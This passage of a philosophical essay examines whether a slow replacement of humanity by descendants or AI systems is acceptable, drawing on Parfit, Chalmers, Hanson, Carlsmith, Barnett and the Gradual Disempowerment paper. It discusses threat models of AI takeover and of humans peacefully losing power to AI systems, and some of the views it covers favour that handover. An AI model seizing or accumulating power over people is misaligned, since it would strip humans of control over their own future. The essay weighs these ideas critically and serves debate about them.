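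Panickssery says that this might be fine if she were certain that the simulation had no bugs and that the uploads really were her family, living lives as real as their present ones. The simulation would also have to include every intermediate life in full, because she values her children for their own sake and not as a means of producing grandchildren.

At a million times normal speed, the simulation would run through six and a half million years in six and a half years. In calendar time, that is nearly as quick as the five-year replacement that most people find alarming. So if Panickssery accepts the simulation, she can't think that calendar time matters in itself. She wants the lives to take place one after another, with no great leap between them.

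Her description overlooks a difficulty. The family inside the computer experiences evolution, but their neighbours outside see a household disappear and a crowd of strangers come back six years later to repopulate the planet. The neighbours did not give rise to these strangers or endorse them, so for them it is the llama history. A defender of generational handover therefore has to add that the conditions must hold for everyone affected, or the view would permit a few people's descendants to replace everyone else.

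The case also depends on the assumption that uploads could be family. In a post on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked Robin Hanson, who had written a book about a society of emulated human minds, to rate several futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually go extinct naturally, 5 to one in which emulated minds are developed, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans die out a year after that. Caplan answered that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even infinitely many emulations would not mitigate it. Hanson protested that a tenth of a point is a huge loss if the whole future is worth a huge amount. Panickssery's answer on the simulation puts her closer to Hanson than one might expect, because it implies that someone can be one of her kind without a biological body.

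Her other hard case is editing herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant. She is unsure but leans towards accepting it, provided she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. Nobody is born or dies in this case, so the change no longer depends on one generation replacing another.

| Case | Does each stage grow out of the one before? | Does each stage endorse the next? | Are the steps small? | Panickssery's verdict |
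|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimps evolve into humans | Yes | No | Yes | Acceptable |
| Llamas displace chimps | No | Not stated | No | Unacceptable |
| Fast, faithful simulation | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Perhaps fine |
| Editing oneself gene by gene | Yes | Required | Yes | Unsure, maybe yes |

Her verdicts follow the second and fourth columns, not the total time or whether one generation lives through the whole change. Her separate, practical reason for going slowly is that evolution has a good record and a faster method might go wrong. That reason would no longer apply if someone made a fast method reliable.

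One reader of the essay replied that anyone who is content for her grandchildren to replace her is already a kind of successionist and disagrees only about the terms. That conclusion is too hasty, since a person can care a great deal about who her successors are without treating the matter as negotiable. But Panickssery still needs to explain what "growing out of" means once it requires neither biology nor birth. Philosophers have worked on a similar problem about individual people for much longer.

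### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Mind Uploading* (2014), by the philosopher David Chalmers, reprints part of a 2010 paper on whether a person could survive being moved from a brain to a computer. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns how it behaves, and takes over its work. That device or others like it then do the same for the next neuron, until no biological neurons remain. Chalmers uses this procedure in two arguments with different conclusions.

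The argument about consciousness concerns whether the finished system has any experiences. Since every device does exactly what its neuron did, the person behaves as before and says that nothing has changed. Chalmers considers three things that might happen to her consciousness:

- It could vanish suddenly, but then the replacement of a single tiny component would have extinguished a whole mind.
- It could fade, but then at some stage she would be seeing in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever.
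- It could stay the same throughout, which Chalmers finds by far the most plausible.

If he is right, a perfect functional copy of a human brain is conscious, whatever it is made of. This would help Panickssery with the simulated family. But we could infer little from this about other AI systems, because nobody made them by copying a brain neuron by neuron, and people could still end up handing over to an unconscious machine.

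The second argument is about identity. An identical twin can be conscious without being you, so a conscious upload might be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave, whose doctors replace 1 percent of his brain with silicon every month for 100 months. Replacing 1 percent surely doesn't turn Dave into a different person, so he is the same person each month as he was the month before. The fully silicon Dave at the end is therefore still Dave.

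Someone who rejects the conclusion could say that one of the monthly operations killed Dave, but if the operations get smaller, they have to say that replacing one neuron killed him. Neurons die in everyone's brain all the time, so this would suggest that ordinary neuron loss could kill us too. The other option is to say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies gradually. Chalmers thinks that the same reasoning would threaten our ordinary survival, because our brains also replace their matter over the years.

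He also predicts that if gradual uploading ever happens, nearly everybody will come to accept it as survival, because their uploaded friends will seem unchanged. This is probably true, but it would be equally true if the procedure killed people, since the upload would say "I'm still here" either way.

### Does slowness help a person survive?

Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest method, but he extends his argument for it to instant uploading. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. In the limit, a machine replaces the whole brain at once.

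Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, take this further by comparing gradual replacement with scan-and-copy, a procedure that freezes the brain, slices and scans it, and builds an artificial brain from the data. Many people think that the person survives gradual replacement, while scan-and-copy produces only a copy. To show that this is inconsistent, Wiley and Koene compare both procedures with instant replacement. It differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and from scan-and-copy mainly in where the new brain is, since the artificial neurons appear microns away from the old ones instead of across the room. They see no speed or distance at which survival could plausibly give way to death, so they conclude that a person survives all three procedures or none.

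The philosopher Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that people already think speed matters for ordinary objects. A tree survives when it loses its leaves and grows new ones over the seasons, but destroying and replacing all its cells in the same instant would leave us with a different tree. Similarly, a car remains the same car if it gets new parts over the years, but not if it is rebuilt overnight entirely from new parts.

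Weber thinks the speed of replacement matters only because of how it affects causation within an object. In his view, an object persists only if its earlier states cause its later ones from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. A new part takes some time to start working with the others and become one of the old parts. Slow replacement allows that time, so at every moment mostly old parts determine what the object does next, whereas instant replacement leaves no old parts to do so.

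He illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, at any moment after the start three parts are new and 97 are old. If five are replaced per unit, 85 are old, and if ten are, 70 are old. By the same arithmetic, at 33 per unit only one part would be old.

This view is the best explanation I can reconstruct of why gradual replacement might matter, because it gives a reason beyond a feeling about speed.

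This view also fits Panickssery's verdict on the simulation. If a computer runs evolution a million times faster, children also grow up a million times faster, so newcomers still have time to become part of the family before the next ones arrive. In Weber's model, the proportion of old parts would stay the same.

### Turning into Greta Garbo

Dave's new parts do exactly what his old ones did, so after 100 months he has the same memories and the same character. A species that evolves into something else changes much more than its material. The closer comparison is the Combined Spectrum, a thought experiment in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

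Parfit imagines a range of operations on himself. At the near end, the surgeons do nothing. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells with slightly different ones, so that he loses a few memories, seems to remember a little of Greta Garbo's life, and starts to enjoy acting. Further along, they replace more cells, and the patient who wakes up is more like Garbo in body and mind. At the far end, they destroy Parfit's brain and body and build from new matter a replica of Garbo at 30.

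One could say that Parfit would survive every operation in the range if the surgeons used exact duplicates of his own cells. One can't say this when the person at the far end is Garbo, because she clearly isn't him. So either a few cells and one small change of character make the difference between life and death somewhere along the range, or the question "Will that be me?" has no answer in the middle cases. Trying the operations wouldn't help, since a patient's belief about who he is doesn't determine who he is.

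Parfit chooses the second possibility. He thinks that a person's existence over time consists in physical and psychological connections, with no further all-or-nothing fact, such as the presence of a soul. In his view, once we know which connections will hold, we know everything about what will happen. The cases in his spectrum are alternative operations, each performed in one go, and in the case at the far end, he is gone. He therefore doesn't use the spectrum to show that people can survive any change made in small enough steps.

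The important question for generational handover is what should matter to us if identity has no sharp boundary. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit answers that what matters is mostly psychological continuity and connectedness. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering what one did yesterday or carrying out a plan made last year. Continuity needs only overlapping links. An eighty-year-old woman may have forgotten her childhood but remember being forty, when she still remembered being ten. She is continuous with the ten-year-old through the years between, though few direct connections may be left.

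Changing in small steps can preserve continuity indefinitely, but it doesn't guarantee any connectedness between the first stage and the last. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even a complete redesign of her mind, if it happens one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. A slow enough conversion of Parfit into Garbo would seem to pass this test, even though nothing of Parfit's character would be left. That may comfort someone who wants only continuity, which is all Panickssery's exception requires, but not someone who wants something in particular to last.

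### Small steps can end anywhere

The most general objection to the exception comes from the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap. If that is always true, someone can remove grains one at a time until a single grain is left, and that grain must still be a heap. This conclusion is false, even though each step seems acceptable.

Generational handover has the same form. If a small change is always acceptable, enough small changes can lead to descendants who are cruel or who feel nothing. Panickssery's conditions concern how each generation relates to the next and do not directly limit what the eventual descendants are like.

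Her argument is also weaker in one respect than Chalmers's argument about Dave. Identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Chalmers can therefore rely on logic to get from the monthly steps to the final result. Being an acceptable successor isn't transitive. A woman may approve of her daughter's way of life, and her daughter may approve of the granddaughter's, while the woman herself is appalled by the granddaughter's. So a defender of the whole chain needs an extra moral premise, that a series of permissible handovers is always permissible as a whole. Philosophers have looked for counterexamples to principles of this kind, such as the self-torturer, who accepts a long series of tiny increases in pain for money and ends up in agony.

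A defender can reply that each generation's endorsement of the next prevents drift toward a bad outcome, because no generation would knowingly make its children cruel. This works as long as each generation still has roughly the standards that make cruelty look bad. If those standards also shift, every generation could approve of its successors and the chain could still end in an outcome the first would have hated.

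Another reply is that the paradox proves too much, because it can also be run backwards. If we start from the claim that remote, alien descendants would be unacceptable, we can conclude that nobody should have children who differ at all from their parents, which is also absurd. We can know that two things differ greatly without being able to say where the difference begins, so we can't use the paradox alone to judge whether the far end of a chain is good or bad.

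We can also draw a line without claiming to have discovered it. Parfit points out that we could decide to call ten grains a heap and nine grains not. Laws about voting ages work this way. A society could likewise decide that humans must always make certain decisions, even though nobody can show that the next decision on the list is different in kind. Weber suggests a less arbitrary view, in which survival is full above some threshold of immanent causation and borderline below it, though he allows that the threshold itself may be blurred. He admits that this is much harder to accept about oneself than about a tree.

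### From one person to a species

Dave has a reason to care about gradual uploading that no species has. If the procedure works, he will be there at the end to enjoy his new brain. In a generational handover, everyone alive at the start dies before the end, and different people take their place. The arguments about persons are meant to show that somebody survives, so they can't show that a slow replacement is good for its first generation in the way that uploading may be good for Dave.

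A species survives by producing new members as the old ones die. *Dissolving the Thread of Personal Identity*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who describes a man's whole life, seen across time, as a long pink worm with a baby at one end and an old man at the other. Each worm branches off from earlier ones, so the human race is like a single vine, and people look entirely separate only when the vine is viewed at a single moment. On this picture, descent gives a species the kind of continuity that a body gives a person.

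The vine supports Panickssery's distinction between evolution and displacement, but physical continuity is easy to preserve. Llamas and chimps are on the same vine if we trace it back far enough. Most branches also end. When a population evolves, some members leave many descendants and others leave none, so even the history Panickssery accepts contains much quiet displacement.

Parfit's view of persons is easier to accept for groups. He compares a person to a nation, whose existence consists in people living together in certain ways on some territory. In *A Response* (1987), he describes a club that stops meeting. Years later, some people start a club with the same name and rules, and perhaps a few of the old members. Most of us would see no point in arguing about whether it is the same club. If humanity is like this, the question "Will our descendants still be human?" may have no answer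 partway through a long change, and we would do better to ask which of the things we care about will remain.

Whether people mourn a lost language can depend on how it was replaced. Latin turned into Italian without any generation of children failing to understand its parents, and hardly anyone mourns Latin as something Italian destroyed. People do mourn a language when its speakers' children grow up speaking a neighbour's language instead. The old language disappears from everyday speech in both cases, but Italian grew out of Latin, which is close to what Panickssery seems to want for humanity. Someone who loved Latin for its grammar might still feel that slow change had taken away what he valued.

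### Whether AI systems grow out of humanity

Even if all this is right, it may not apply to AI systems. Companies build them while humans go on having children of their own. An AI system that takes over a job or a government department isn't a later stage of the person who used to do the work. Panickssery herself says the simulated family is very far from what most AI researchers are thinking of building.

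One reply is that if people gradually replaced parts of their own brains, or had children who did, the resulting beings would grow out of humans in the way that Dave's silicon brain grows out of his biological one. This answers the objection only for a future in which humans become the machines, not for one in which humans build machines and then dwindle.

A more ambitious reply is that descent doesn't have to be genetic. Adopted children belong fully to their families because their families bring them up. Weber's account of how new parts become old ones suggests a similar test for a society. At today's birth rate, people under twenty make up roughly 2.6 billion of the world's 8.3 billion, so just under a third of humanity is always new. It remains the same society because the other two-thirds have years to raise the newcomers. If AI systems joined human life slowly enough for people to shape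 each new group, they might become part of that society too.

Slowness would matter here, but it would not be enough. A company can start thousands of copies of an AI system in a day, and if earlier AI systems shape later ones with little human involvement, the new systems are joining each other rather than us. Adoption also normally adds a child to a family that continues. A couple who adopted a child on the understanding that their other children would have no children of their own would be more like the chimps who made way for the llamas. Hanson, who regards AI systems as humanity's descendants, would probably reject this comparison.

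## AI as humanity's descendants, and the fear of fast change

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. People who live long enough have always seen younger people with different values take over. If change speeds up, this will happen to people alive now on a much larger scale, with or without advanced AI. Hanson regards AI systems as another kind of strange descendant, and thinks we should be about as tolerant of them as we are of our great-grandchildren.

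### The argument from value drift

Hanson's argument has three premises, none of which mentions AI:

- Human cultures are very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
- Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
- Those rates will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, even purely biological descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours. Some of them may arrive while we are still alive, and they will be more powerful than we are.

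The third premise extrapolates from a long acceleration in economic growth. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases three debates in which Hanson defended these ideas. In one, Hanson says that 20,000 years ago the economy doubled every 250,000 years, that a few centuries ago it doubled every 1,000 years, and that it now doubles about every 15 years. At fifty times today's rate, it would double every three or four months. If values changed at the same pace, a mother and daughter whose lives overlapped by fifty years would see as much change in that time as 2,500 years would bring at the present rate.

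Hanson then compares this future with the one many people fear, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. In the feared future, the descendants are made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh, which he doubts matters much, and the change happens much faster, which he finds implausible. He also thinks a lone AI would be less likely than a world of competing agents to respect the property of obsolete humans. In the future he expects, older minds might retire to the margins and live off their investments, but he admits that nothing guarantees this.

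Hanson had already made the point about speed in 2012, in a comment on Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion*. The paper warned that humans would have nothing to offer machines that were better at everything, and that such machines might destroy what we value unless someone programmed them to preserve it. Hanson quoted this warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" to show that it didn't depend on AI. In his view, the real problem is that the world changes faster while people live as long as before, or longer, so older people share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike.

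On Hanson's account, slow replacement is better because it causes less conflict among people who are alive at the same time. In the three-hundred-year handover, each generation would face only a modest gap between its own values and its children's. If people lived to four hundred, the same handover would set the first generation against the last. This reason for preferring slow replacement doesn't depend on whether the first generation would have approved of the outcome.

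Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to slow AI development until someone knew how to give AI systems stable, desirable goals. Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism", because it sacrifices growth to control what future minds will value. It would also require every team building AI to agree to use approved values, or the first successful team to stop all the others. He doubts this is feasible and worries about the power it would take, but accepts that the option deserves consideration. One reply was that developers can't avoid choosing an AI's values, so if designing friendly AI counts as brainwashing, designing unfriendly AI does too.

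### How far human values can drift

The argument assumes that human values can change almost without limit, and several people have questioned this. In the debates that Lantz paraphrases, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that people's tastes change while deeper values, such as enjoying their experiences, do not. Hanson answers that people in the ancient world cared much less about happiness than we do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, or of most other past civilisations. This suggests that human values have so far varied within a range he finds tolerable.

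In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson presents language models' classifications of cultural trends since 1400. Of the trends the models could classify, 89 percent in the last century moved towards the way of life he associates with foragers, which includes democracy, travel and promiscuity. Between 1400 and 1726, only 37 percent did. He thinks this is because farming societies needed obedience and hierarchy, and wealth has since relaxed that pressure. The classifications are rough, but if he is right, recent change has partly been a return to an older way of life, which makes it weaker evidence that human values could end up anywhere.

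There may also be a limit unrelated to biology. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, because a culture that let all its members starve would not have lasted. Once AI systems can do all the work, a culture could prosper while the humans in it died out. I consider this the most serious problem for Hanson's comparison, because past cultures, however strange, faced a constraint that future ones may not.

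### What makes an AI system a descendant

Hanson means "descendant" literally. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines genes as whatever parts of a person code for her behaviour and that of her descendants. These were mostly DNA for billions of years, but he thinks most human "genes" have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AI systems human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, art, law and democracy. Those systems will help build later ones and pass the tendencies on.

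Hanson adds that natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones, over creatures that put their own generation first. He compares AI to settling space. Someone might want to keep everybody on Earth in case people in space one day outnumber and kill those who stayed behind, but there are no rivals in space yet, and the settlers would be our own descendants. He thinks AI systems will similarly be descendants who settle the space of possible minds.

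He allows one exception, for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. This exception could cover most of humanity. Most people have no part in building AI systems and may see them as somebody else's descendants, especially if their own children have to compete with these systems for work, land and influence.

*Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (Hanson 2026) responds to critics who consider it a bad metaphor to call AIs humanity's descendants. Hanson appeals to a general theory of Darwinian selection, in which descendants are future things that resemble earlier things because the earlier things caused them. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those pebbles are technically its descendants, although friction soon ends the line of descent. A computer virus also has descendants, and so does a novel that leads other authors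 to write similar books.

A definition this broad can't show that we owe descendants anything. Someone replying to the 2012 comment had already pointed out that we could call a nuclear weapon design our child without treating it like one. Hanson therefore adds that the descendants most deserving of indulgence are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He expects advanced AI systems to do well by these standards.

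The standard about harm counts against AI in the three-hundred-year story, because our human descendants die out. AI systems that left room for those descendants would do better. The standard about spreading may help to predict who will inherit the world, but it is an odd guide to whom we should treat kindly, because nobody thinks we should be kind to a parasite for spreading widely. One of Hanson's readers objects more generally that biology and tradition have taught people to care about human descendants, and that calling AI systems descendants gives nobody a reason to care about them too.

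### One percent per generation

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his debate with Hanson, says that the rate of change matters most. According to Lantz's paraphrase, he thinks people are comfortable with each generation changing by 1 percent, even if the future eventually becomes very different. An abrupt takeover is more worrying, partly because people have much less chance to influence what replaces them.

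If each generation keeps 99 percent of its parents' values and nothing lost comes back, 89 percent of the original values would remain after the twelve generations of the three-hundred-year story. Getting down to 1 percent would take about 460 generations, or 11,500 years. To get there in three hundred years, each generation would have to give up nearly a third of its parents' values. So someone who is comfortable with a 1 percent loss per generation need not be comfortable with a three-hundred-year replacement.

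Hanson replies that many people who object to the speed of an AI takeover admit, when questioned, that they really object to how different AI would be. In his view, a sudden takeover just brings forward a change that would otherwise happen in the distant future. He also thinks it unfair to compare the strangest AI systems of the far future with today's humans, since the first advanced AI systems will be a lot like us and far-future humans may not be. This reply doesn't address Aaronson's point about influence, because two processes could have equally strange results and the slower one would still have given more people a chance to affect the outcome.

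### Progress through ignorance

Hanson thinks that most people have always feared change, and that they would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. They have usually let change happen because they dismiss radical futures as science fiction. Fifty years ago, he says, the public thought it could see a nuclear-powered future unusually clearly, and effectively voted against it. Something similar happened more recently with human genetic engineering. If long-term change has been good overall, that is partly because people didn't see it coming. He worries that people now have another clear view of the future, this time with AI, and that they will stop this change, then the next, until progress ends.

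There was no referendum on the Industrial Revolution, so it is hard to test whether people would have consented to it. When Mowshowitz asks what people from the past would object to in today's world, Hanson lists the neglect of their gods and family lineages, disrespect for elders, self-indulgence and promiscuity. Mowshowitz thinks they would be shocked at first but would come to approve of most of what has changed, including the abolition of slavery. Hanson concedes that people might adapt to a strange future and learn to like it, even if they reject it when somebody describes it to them.

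The nuclear example doesn't clearly support him either. Mowshowitz argues that if people could have seen a world with abundant nuclear energy, they would have recognised it as good. In that case, their mistake was due to poor foresight, and they would have said yes if they had known more about the future.

If Hanson is right about the past, though, people who understood the changes would have refused them. People can consent only to what they understand, so past generations accepted the changes without consenting to them. Anyone who is glad that the changes happened must then conclude either that a change to a whole society can be permissible without consent if it turns out well enough, or that the changes wronged the people who lived through them, even though we benefit.

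The argument also makes it harder to defend AI by saying that people accept it. If they accept it because they don't believe much will change, their acceptance is no evidence that they agree to what is coming. People may be able to consent to some uses of AI without knowing all the effects, as they can with a drug whose side effects are unknown. But a company that kept quiet because it expected the public to refuse would be relying on something much closer to deception. Hanson can't be accused of this, since he has spent decades openly describing strange futures.

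His best argument against giving people a veto is that enforcing one would require some form of global government, which nobody has much experience with and which could go badly wrong. Societies have changed in a decentralised way, and places that refused to change have lost out to places that changed, so a refusal would not last without such a government. Stopping AI would also mean restraining people who want it and imposing a different future on them, so consent is a problem for both sides.

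Hanson has since become much more worried about cultural change. The interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* opens with his remark that cultural evolution is humanity's superpower "and we broke it". *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he describes feeling "betrayed and adrift" because he has lost trust in his own culture. His claim that AI systems are humanity's descendants could still be true, but if cultural change can now threaten civilisation, past progress is a poor reason to expect the next unforeseen change to go well.

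### If human drift would be bad too

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written a careful reply to Hanson's critique. He divides the critique into two claims, that AI systems will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people assume. He finds parts of it implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort about trying to control the values of the future.

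Hanson supports the claim about AI by saying that companies will design AI systems for roles humans used to fill, and that laws and social pressure will restrain these systems as they restrain us. Carlsmith objects that a system can fit into the economy without having human values. He also doubts that laws against murder and theft would keep protecting humans once AI systems held most of the hard power. Fearing someone because he is likely to kill you isn't prejudice, and Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI fear it for this kind of reason. They generally care about the welfare of digital minds and don't object to what those minds are made of.

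Carlsmith is willing to suppose that Hanson is right that, without AI, our descendants' values would drift until they built a world we considered worthless. He points out that this would be a reason to try harder to influence the future rather than to relax about AI. Hanson has argued that the cases of future humans and AI are alike, but one can respond by worrying about both.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost any beings will be glad that nobody prevented them from having their values. If we created a civilisation devoted to maximising suffering, its members would be glad too. He would ask instead whether the Greeks, after careful reflection, would be glad that they had left us alone. Perhaps Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, in which case preventing its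 abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change values. He seems to be saying that the Greeks would have been horrified even on reflection, and that we should still follow their example.

Carlsmith also rejects the idea that influencing future values always amounts to brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and someone diverts the boulder so that it creates a different person. She has not altered anybody's mind. He accepts that training an AI system may be different, because developers repeatedly change a mind that already exists. Panickssery's condition that each generation endorse the next would rule out drift that horrifies people on reflection, but it would not settle whether approval counts when people's values have already changed.

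### Aristocrats, retirees and children

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He accepts that humans will probably lose most of their power and thinks this could be good. He opposes violent disempowerment but distinguishes it from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans end up with a much smaller share of wealth, prestige and decision-making, but nobody kills them, robs them or takes away their legal rights.

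Barnett's main historical example is the European aristocracy. In the eighteenth century, aristocrats owned most of the land and dominated politics. Industrialisation greatly reduced their power as a class, but many invested in industry and became richer, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. They might have delayed the change by a few decades if they had tried to stop it. But a class has no interests apart from those of its members, and many members were better off without the delay. Barnett thinks individual humans could similarly prosper while humanity's influence declined.

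Barnett took the example of the English aristocracy from *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay that treats it as a warning. The aristocrats owned the capital of their day and controlled the government when industrialisation began, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. New kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, grew much faster than land, and it was hard to know in advance which ventures to buy. David Duvenaud also uses the aristocracy as a warning in his interview with Wiblin. The two readings are compatible, because Barnett's concerns how well individual aristocrats lived and the other concerns how much power they kept as a group.

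Even the claim about individuals is uncertain, and readers of the essay disagreed about it. Some pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, while others asked about the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Individual examples can mislead, because families that kept their wealth are easier to remember than those that lost it. One reader cited an estimate of three to four million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe, out of 170 to 190 million people, and doubted that many of their descendants still live off land rents. Another asked for a breakdown of what typically happened to aristocrats during industrialisation, but nobody produced one.

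A more important difference is that aristocrats' descendants were still human. A ruined nobleman's grandson could learn a profession, vote, marry into a manufacturing family and become a full member of the society that had displaced his ancestors. The industrial economy also needed his labor. Humans who lose their position to AI systems can't join them in the same way. Barnett suggests that some people might upload their minds, but aristocrats didn't need any such technology to join industrial society.

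In the discussion under Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Ian Turner asked what humans could offer in trade if machines were better at almost everything. Barnett answered that humans would still own land, businesses and investments, and could live off them as retirees do. Turner replied that if AI systems were better at managing capital, they would eventually own all of it.

A calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of all capital and earn 5 percent a year, while AI systems start with 1 percent and earn 10 percent, and everyone reinvests everything. After about a century, each side owns half, and human wealth has grown more than a hundredfold. After two centuries, humans own less than 1 percent, but they are richer than they were a century earlier. Nobody has stolen anything, and each generation is much wealthier than its parents. This is the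 peaceful disempowerment that Barnett describes, provided that the law continues to protect human property.

Barnett thinks the law could protect humans from much more powerful AI systems. He argues that any individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of everyone else, because laws protect them. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that would have kept humans out of their habitats. Barnett compares humans to retirees, which is a more favourable comparison. But retirees can vote, and younger people expect to retire themselves, whereas humans in Barnett's future would have little say in the laws, and no AI system would expect to become human.

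Barnett also argues that we may owe AI systems a share of the future for the same reason we owe one to children. We let children grow up, pursue their own goals and become powerful, and he sees no reason to treat a sophisticated AI system differently just because it isn't biological. He imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and rewrite its mind whenever it wants something else. Most people would be horrified, yet he thinks many AI researchers propose something similar for AI. He accepts that there are practical reasons to extend freedoms to AI systems cautiously, since we know much less about how they will behave.

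This is a good argument against treating any conscious AI systems that exist as mere tools. It is a weaker argument for handing them most of the future. A company can shape an AI system's goals in far more detail than parents can shape a child's. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that a company could also train a system to give its legal rights back on request. And if every copy of an AI system is entitled to a child's share, whoever can afford to run the most copies decides who gets most of the inheritance.

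### Whether humanity has ever chosen its future

Disempowerment is a loss only if people had some power to begin with. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, doubts that humanity has ever controlled its future in the relevant sense. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and epidemic disease would follow, and nobody really chose the modern world either. He argues that no generation can choose what comes next as long as competition or random drift is strong.

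Garfinkel doesn't conclude that there is nothing to worry about. He suggests three more precise concerns:

- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity might miss a rare opportunity to coordinate and take control of its future for the first time.

He illustrates the difference between personal and collective control with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep humans in a simulated world. People there may have at least as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers did, but they have far less control over their own lives. He also notes that missing the chance to take control is bad only if the people who took it would choose something better than what would have happened anyway. One reader replied that humanity could lose the potential to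 control its future without ever having had control. That seems right, and a slow replacement could cause this loss as thoroughly as a fast one.

Garfinkel thinks the changes that came with farming were mostly economic and technological, and that values followed, which is close to Hanson's own account. But he rejects Hanson's claim that people worried about value drift have no special reason to focus on AI. He thinks human biology strongly influences values, and AI systems need not share that influence, so AI is a natural thing to worry about even if human values have drifted too. Nobody chose farming, but that doesn't show AI will turn out as well as farming did. He thinks the result could be much worse by our standards than farming was by the standards of hunter-gatherers.

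Barnett uses the same transition to argue for going ahead with AI. In *AI Risks Are Not Fundamentally Unique* (2026), he grants that farming led to violence and slavery and wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures, whose members would have seen this as the end of the world. He is still glad that his ancestors made the trade, and would make a similar one with AI. But many hunter-gatherers made no such trade. Farmers outnumbered them, took their land and sometimes killed them. We are more likely to descend from the farmers, so we can be expected to approve of the change.

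Barnett and his co-founders Besiroglu and Erdil go further than Garfinkel in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley rather than a ship with a captain. They point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as when lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They infer that people will develop any technology that offers a large and quick advantage, including AI that can do every job. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies can still choose to develop some technologies before others.

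Such an argument can leave open how quickly a technology replaces people. Somebody was going to invent the telephone, but that didn't determine how quickly AT&T would replace its operators. Barnett and his co-authors accept that people can delay or regulate a technology even if they can't prevent it. If they are right about everything else, the pace of replacement is one of the few things people can still choose. In a separate comment, Barnett acknowledges that only a small number of people are deciding whether to develop AI at all.

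## The view that slow replacement is worse because nobody gets to refuse it

Barnett and his co-authors think people can influence how fast AI replaces them, even if they can't prevent it. Given that choice, most people would probably want the replacement to be slow. One reason to hesitate is that a slow replacement might never give anyone a chance to refuse it.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Kulveit, Duvenaud and four other researchers, gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system trying to seize it. It doesn't claim that this would be morally worse than a sudden takeover. That conclusion requires the further premise that losing power without a real chance to object is worse than losing it in an open fight.

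### Why institutions serve people

Governments and markets give people much of what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to work in them. Kulveit and his co-authors think the influence people have as workers is easy to overlook, because no society has ever been without it. Even an employer who cares only about profit has to offer wages that somebody will accept, and a dictator who cares only about power needs farmers, tax collectors and soldiers, so he can't let too many of them starve.

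AI could remove this need throughout society. Companies without staff have no reason to pay wages, and people without wages have less to spend, so companies also have less reason to make what those people want. In culture, AI systems could produce most songs, news and political arguments, and provide much of people's companionship.

Governments have often fallen when their officials, police officers and soldiers stopped cooperating. In December 1989, the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he fled the same day. AI systems could replace people in these roles, and automated weapons would not change sides out of sympathy for a crowd.

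People could still vote and shop, but their votes and purchases would have less effect. A member of parliament who relies on AI systems to draft a law, explain it and predict its consequences can vote against it, but will struggle to propose an alternative.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxes are the clearest example of how a government could stop needing its citizens. Suppose a government collects 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion from taxes on people's work and 20 billion from taxes on company profits. AI systems then take over most jobs. Taxes on work fall to 10 billion, while taxes on the profits of AI companies bring in 990 billion. The government now collects ten times as much money and could pay every citizen a generous income.

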